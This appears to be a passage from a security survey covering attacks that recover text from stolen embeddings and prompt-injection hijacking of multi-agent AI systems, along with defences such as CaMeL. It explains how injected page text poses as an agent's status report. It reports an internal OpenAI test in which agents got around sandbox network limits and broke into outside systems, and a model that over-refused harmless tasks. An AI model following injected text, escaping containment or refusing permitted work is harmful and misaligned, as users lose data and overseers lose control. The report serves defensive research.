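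vec2vec did much worse in a later comparison. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tested vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on ten encoder pairs and averaged several runs instead of keeping the best. They measured the share of candidates that were closer to the translated embedding than the correct match was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. vec2vec averaged 0.41 and was at or near chance on half the pairs. mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003, and their own method, GeoWarP, did slightly better. They trained vec2vec on a quarter as much data as the original paper did, but that paper's data-size test suggests that this alone wouldn't explain such poor results.

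The threat is therefore more serious than the original paper showed, even though the original method is less dependable. But Schnaus and colleagues point out that the thief still can't reliably tell from unmatched data whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

### Do encoders really converge?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question the hypothesis behind the attack in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that common measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they compared the real scores with those that arose by chance when they repeatedly shuffled the matched pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

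Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the disagreement arises because different measures test for different kinds of agreement. They say the original hypothesis is about the strongest kind, but its evidence comes from overlapping neighbours, a much weaker kind. Similarity can also come from network design rather than learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612.

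These are good reasons to doubt that all capable networks are approaching one representation. They matter less to a thief, who only needs two particular text encoders to be similar enough. Dar's results even fit the weaker version of the hypothesis. The rotated embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 to the correct embeddings, partly because Dar first subtracted each collection's average. Even so, the nearest embedding was almost always the correct one.

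The shared structure is coarser across different kinds of data. When Schnaus and colleagues aligned image encoders with text encoders, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 on their measure, while CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched pairs, scored 0.0006.

### When the thief can query the encoder

Many companies use a commercial encoder that anyone can pay to query. A thief who works out which one doesn't need to translate the stolen embeddings. The length of the embeddings may help identify the encoder, since different encoders produce embeddings of different lengths.

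The best-known attack for this situation is vec2text, which John Morris, Shmatikov and two colleagues published in 2023. It generates a candidate text, embeds it, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and revises the text to bring the two embeddings closer together. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 18.5% and 31.6% with Mistral's encoder. These figures ignore differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. The health texts were chatbot prompts, many with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so patient records could be harder to recover. The researchers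 also didn't check how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training beforehand. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings best match the stolen one. But all the reconstruction attacks in that paper's comparison require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker with neither can still recover some information from stolen embeddings.

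In all these experiments, researchers made the embeddings from existing text collections. The results show what an attacker could do with a stolen database, but a company's files may be longer, messier and more specialised than those texts.

### Protecting stored embeddings

A popular defence is to add a small random amount to every number in an embedding. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 severely disrupts inversion while barely affecting search and other uses.

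Wang and colleagues then built an attack that expects the noise. Ordinary vec2text struggles because both the stolen embedding and the embedding of each guess are noisy, so it wastes effort correcting random differences. The new attack first trains a network to remove noise, using only noisy examples, and then inverts the cleaned embeddings. They scored the reconstructions by BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1:

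| Attack on GTR embeddings | BLEU |
|---|---|
| vec2text, no noise | 0.63 |
| vec2text, with noise | 0.13 |
| vec2text retrained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 |
| Attack that removes noise first | 0.49 |

Doubling the noise only lowered the new attack's score to 0.40. Unlike the thief in Jha's paper, this attacker could query the protected encoder. But noise may also be a weak defence against translation, because mini-vec2vec fits its rotation to thousands of embeddings at once, so much of the random error should cancel out, although each translated embedding would remain noisy.

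Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each embedding back to a standard length. A secret rotation would preserve search quality because it leaves every similarity unchanged, but mini-vec2vec is designed to find unknown rotations. Any defence that preserves all the similarities also preserves the pattern that translation relies on, so a company should expect some trade-off between privacy and search quality and measure it on its own data.

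Encrypting the stored files avoids that trade-off, but it protects mainly against someone who steals a disk or a backup. It does little against an intruder who reads embeddings through a running database that decrypts them for search.

Jha and colleagues conclude that embeddings reveal almost as much as their inputs. Their own leakage results are weaker than this claim, especially for medical records, and its best support comes from attacks in which the attacker can query the encoder. They don't give database operators instructions based on this conclusion, but we can reasonably infer that a company should guard a vector database as carefully as the documents behind it. Elaasar and Lopes recommend much the same, with access controls and retention rules that suit the original text. In practice, an employee who isn't allowed to open a file shouldn't be able to export its embedding, and a company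 that deletes a document should also delete its embedding and any backup copies.

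## Web pages and files that take over multi-agent systems

An attacker who has never seen the company's models, database or code can still attack its assistant through what the assistant reads. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, and an attacker has written part of that page. The company's models are sound, and the attacker controls nothing but the page. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that one page or file can be enough to make a multi-agent system run the attacker's code on the user's device.

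### How text on a page becomes an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads during a task. An agent that browses the web and runs code is an easy target, because the attacker has only one model to mislead.

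Multi-agent systems often split these jobs between an agent that browses but can't run code and one that runs code but doesn't browse. An orchestrator, usually a language model too, reads what each agent sends back and decides which agent acts next.

Those messages contain the data the agent went to fetch, such as the supplier's prices, and a status report on whether the agent finished, what went wrong and what remains to do. The orchestrator should use the data only as material for the answer, and plan its next step from the status report. But both arrive as ordinary prose in the same message, and nothing reliably marks which words came from the agent and which came from the page.

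The attacker therefore writes page text that resembles a status report. The web agent includes this text in its reply, and the orchestrator treats it as the agent's own account of the task and instructs the code-running agent based on it. Security researchers call a program in the web agent's position a confused deputy, because the attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks.

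Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking because it changes which agents act, in what order and on what. The attack can work even if the agent that reads the page does its job and reports what it found, whereas an ordinary injection is meant to make that agent abandon its task.

### What the experiments found

The researchers built systems with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and ran them on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They tried each variant of the attack ten times. For comparison, they tried ordinary prompt injections, asked the systems directly to run the same harmful code, and gave them harmless tasks.

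On average, the hijacks succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, while the ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 1%. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when the researchers asked it directly, but systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web-based trials, depending on the orchestrator.

Ten trials give only a rough figure, since nine successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Some averages in the first version of the paper also don't match the results for individual models. The web and local-file averages for AutoGen seem to be swapped, and the individual web results average between about 67% and 77%. Neither problem changes the main finding, because the gap between the hijacks and the older injections is so large. The models' age is a better reason for caution, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 both date from 2024.

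### Why the models' refusals didn't help

GPT-4o refused a harmful request when it was given the whole request, but no agent in the multi-agent system received it whole. The web agent received a harmless page to read. The orchestrator received a report, apparently from its own web agent, about an unfinished task. The code-running agent received an instruction from the orchestrator, whose instructions it normally carries out. Each model could respond reasonably to its own input, and the system as a whole would still run the attacker's code.

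Triedman and colleagues also found that hijacks could succeed even when an individual agent explicitly identified the text as unsafe. Identifying the danger protects the user only if something in the system then stops the next step.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They focus mostly on threats that have rarely been seen in practice yet, such as agents that secretly collude. The hijacking experiments are a more concrete case, because all the agents were trying to help the user.

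### The same attack on another framework

In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits credits Triedman and colleagues with discovering the attack and rebuilds it on Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework the original researchers hadn't tested. The company's working demonstrations show that the problem extends beyond the original frameworks, but without success rates they don't show how often the attack works.

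In several of the demonstrations, a common protection fails. In one, a malicious page gets the web agent to save a false user preference, which later misdirects the system when the user asks about a different page. Checking only the second page would miss the cause. In another, a model screens all content from the web, but the attacker's text is inside the web address the user pasted in, which the model doesn't screen.

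Even if the code-running agent is isolated from the user's computer, an attacker may still be able to make the system send out private data if the system can access that data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world.

Trail of Bits recommends that builders first ask whether they need more than one agent. Those who do should treat each agent as possibly compromised and put security checks in the orchestration layer, as ordinary code that no agent can bypass with persuasive text. Each message would carry a record of where its contents came from, and the code would block actions that content from that source shouldn't be able to trigger.

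### Newer models are harder to mislead

Developers have since trained their models to resist injected instructions, and the improvement is large. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan and its partners. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

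Later models do better still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection.

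OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but higher ones when the instructions came through tools and outside content, the route that malicious web pages and files take. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

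Most of these tests put a single model in front of hostile content. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested newer models in multi-agent systems. They cite Triedman and colleagues and adopt their term for the attack. They took AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections, and divided its tools among several agents under an orchestrator. The table shows how the systems did without any added protection, with 949 attack trials per model:

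| Model in every agent | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

A low attack rate doesn't always mean good security. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed so few harmless tasks that it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. GPT-5.5 is the most encouraging case, since it did the most useful work and never followed an injection.

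But AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones adapted to the model might succeed. It also tests only single agents, so its results don't show how GPT-5.5 would handle text designed to fool an orchestrator. Even a 2% success rate would be a problem for a company whose assistant reads thousands of outside documents, because an attacker can keep trying with little effort.

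### Keeping instructions and data apart

Another approach is to design the system so that a misled model can do less harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. The first sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan, stores the second model's answers as variables, and tags each with its source and who may read it.

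Suppose an employee asks the assistant to read an emailed invoice and pay it. The planning model writes the steps: open the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Text hidden in the email can't add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads the email. The text could still make the second model extract the wrong account number. The tags let a company guard against this by having the interpreter block payment to any account number that came from an email unless it matches the supplier's record.

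*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited set of permissions. A sandbox that allows email can't stop an agent from putting confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data came from before each message is sent.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, however, and giving every agent its own copy doesn't secure a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email information about job applicants to an outsider, then asked the system to summarise that information and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

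The first two agents followed their plans. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into the message instructing the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats such messages as coming from its user, so it treated the planted instruction as a user request and sent the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

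They also prove that the problem is general. A system has control-flow integrity if only trusted information determines its plan, and untrusted data can at most select among the plan's existing branches. Suppose agent A has a tool that returns untrusted text. If A can call another agent, B, some user request will lead A to use the tool and then write B's instructions from the result. If A has no agent below it, an agent above can call A, receive the untrusted text, and use it to write new instructions for A. In both cases, untrusted text reaches an agent as an instruction.

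The proof covers systems arranged as a tree, with each agent taking orders from one other, and assumes that agents are flexible enough to accept such requests. It shows that every such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data has at least one vulnerable request. It doesn't show that every request is dangerous, and in the AgentDojo tests, running CaMeL in each agent had already cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the attacks that still worked used boundary laundering.

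Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

The protection makes the systems less useful. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a file is missing, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan allowed for it.

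A cleverer attack might get past Multi-CaMeL despite its perfect score, because the interpreter it inherits can miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data affects a variable. An independent test would be useful because Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is also an author of this study.

### Whether to deploy these systems now

Triedman and colleagues think multi-agent systems lack a trust model like the web browser's. A browser keeps track of which site each script came from and stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data. Until multi-agent systems have a comparable model, the researchers consider an agent unsafe if it both reads untrusted content and takes actions in the outside world. They hold the people who deploy these systems responsible for securing them.

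CaMeL and its successors are attempts at part of such a model, but few companies can use them yet. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, nobody had a production-ready version of CaMeL as of May 2026.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) explain why progress is slow and reach a conclusion similar to that of Triedman and colleagues, whom they don't cite. They argue that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and have separate software check every action against an explicit policy, much as an operating system controls the programs it runs. Their co-author Somesh Jha is a different person from Rishi Jha.

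Agents make that difficult because the right policy depends on what the user has just asked for in ordinary language. Agents also sometimes need to follow instructions they find, such as those in software documentation, so a blanket ban would make them less useful. Once a model has combined several sources, nobody can reliably say which source influenced which part of the answer. The cautious solution is to label the answer with every source, but soon everything carries every label and the labels stop being informative.

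Companies are deploying agents anyway, with safeguards to limit the damage. OpenAI advises security teams to verify whom an agent acts for, restrict what it can access, enforce those limits before harm occurs, and provide ways to review or stop risky activity. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite it as evidence that catalogues of known threats are useful in practice.

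This approach can work well when restricting the assistant does little to reduce its usefulness. If it only summarises web pages, the company can withhold the code-running agent, so a hijacked assistant has nothing dangerous to call. The case for waiting is stronger when a task requires both outside content and a risky action, because the user's safety then depends on the checks between them.

Those checks have failed in commercial products. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven attacks that security researchers had disclosed, ten of them found by their co-author Rehberger. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it mistakenly exempted a simple network-testing command. An instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to leak passwords and keys. Most of the eleven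 cases involve a single agent. They show what an attacker could do to a real product, but not how often criminals carry out such attacks.

A more serious incident at OpenAI had no outside attacker. During internal tests with some safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software to communicate and get around network restrictions. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This wasn't control-flow hijacking, but it shows that isolation can fail even when every direct connection is restricted, because agents may find an indirect one. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the containment was incomplete, and that containment can still work if it also covers shared services.

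Smaller companies may struggle to run agents safely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Kireev, Holz and Rieck, 2026) tested four widely used open-source agents against attackers with modest abilities, and several of the agents' protections failed. Established operating-system security techniques could fix many of the flaws, but running the agents safely required careful configuration and detailed knowledge of how they worked.
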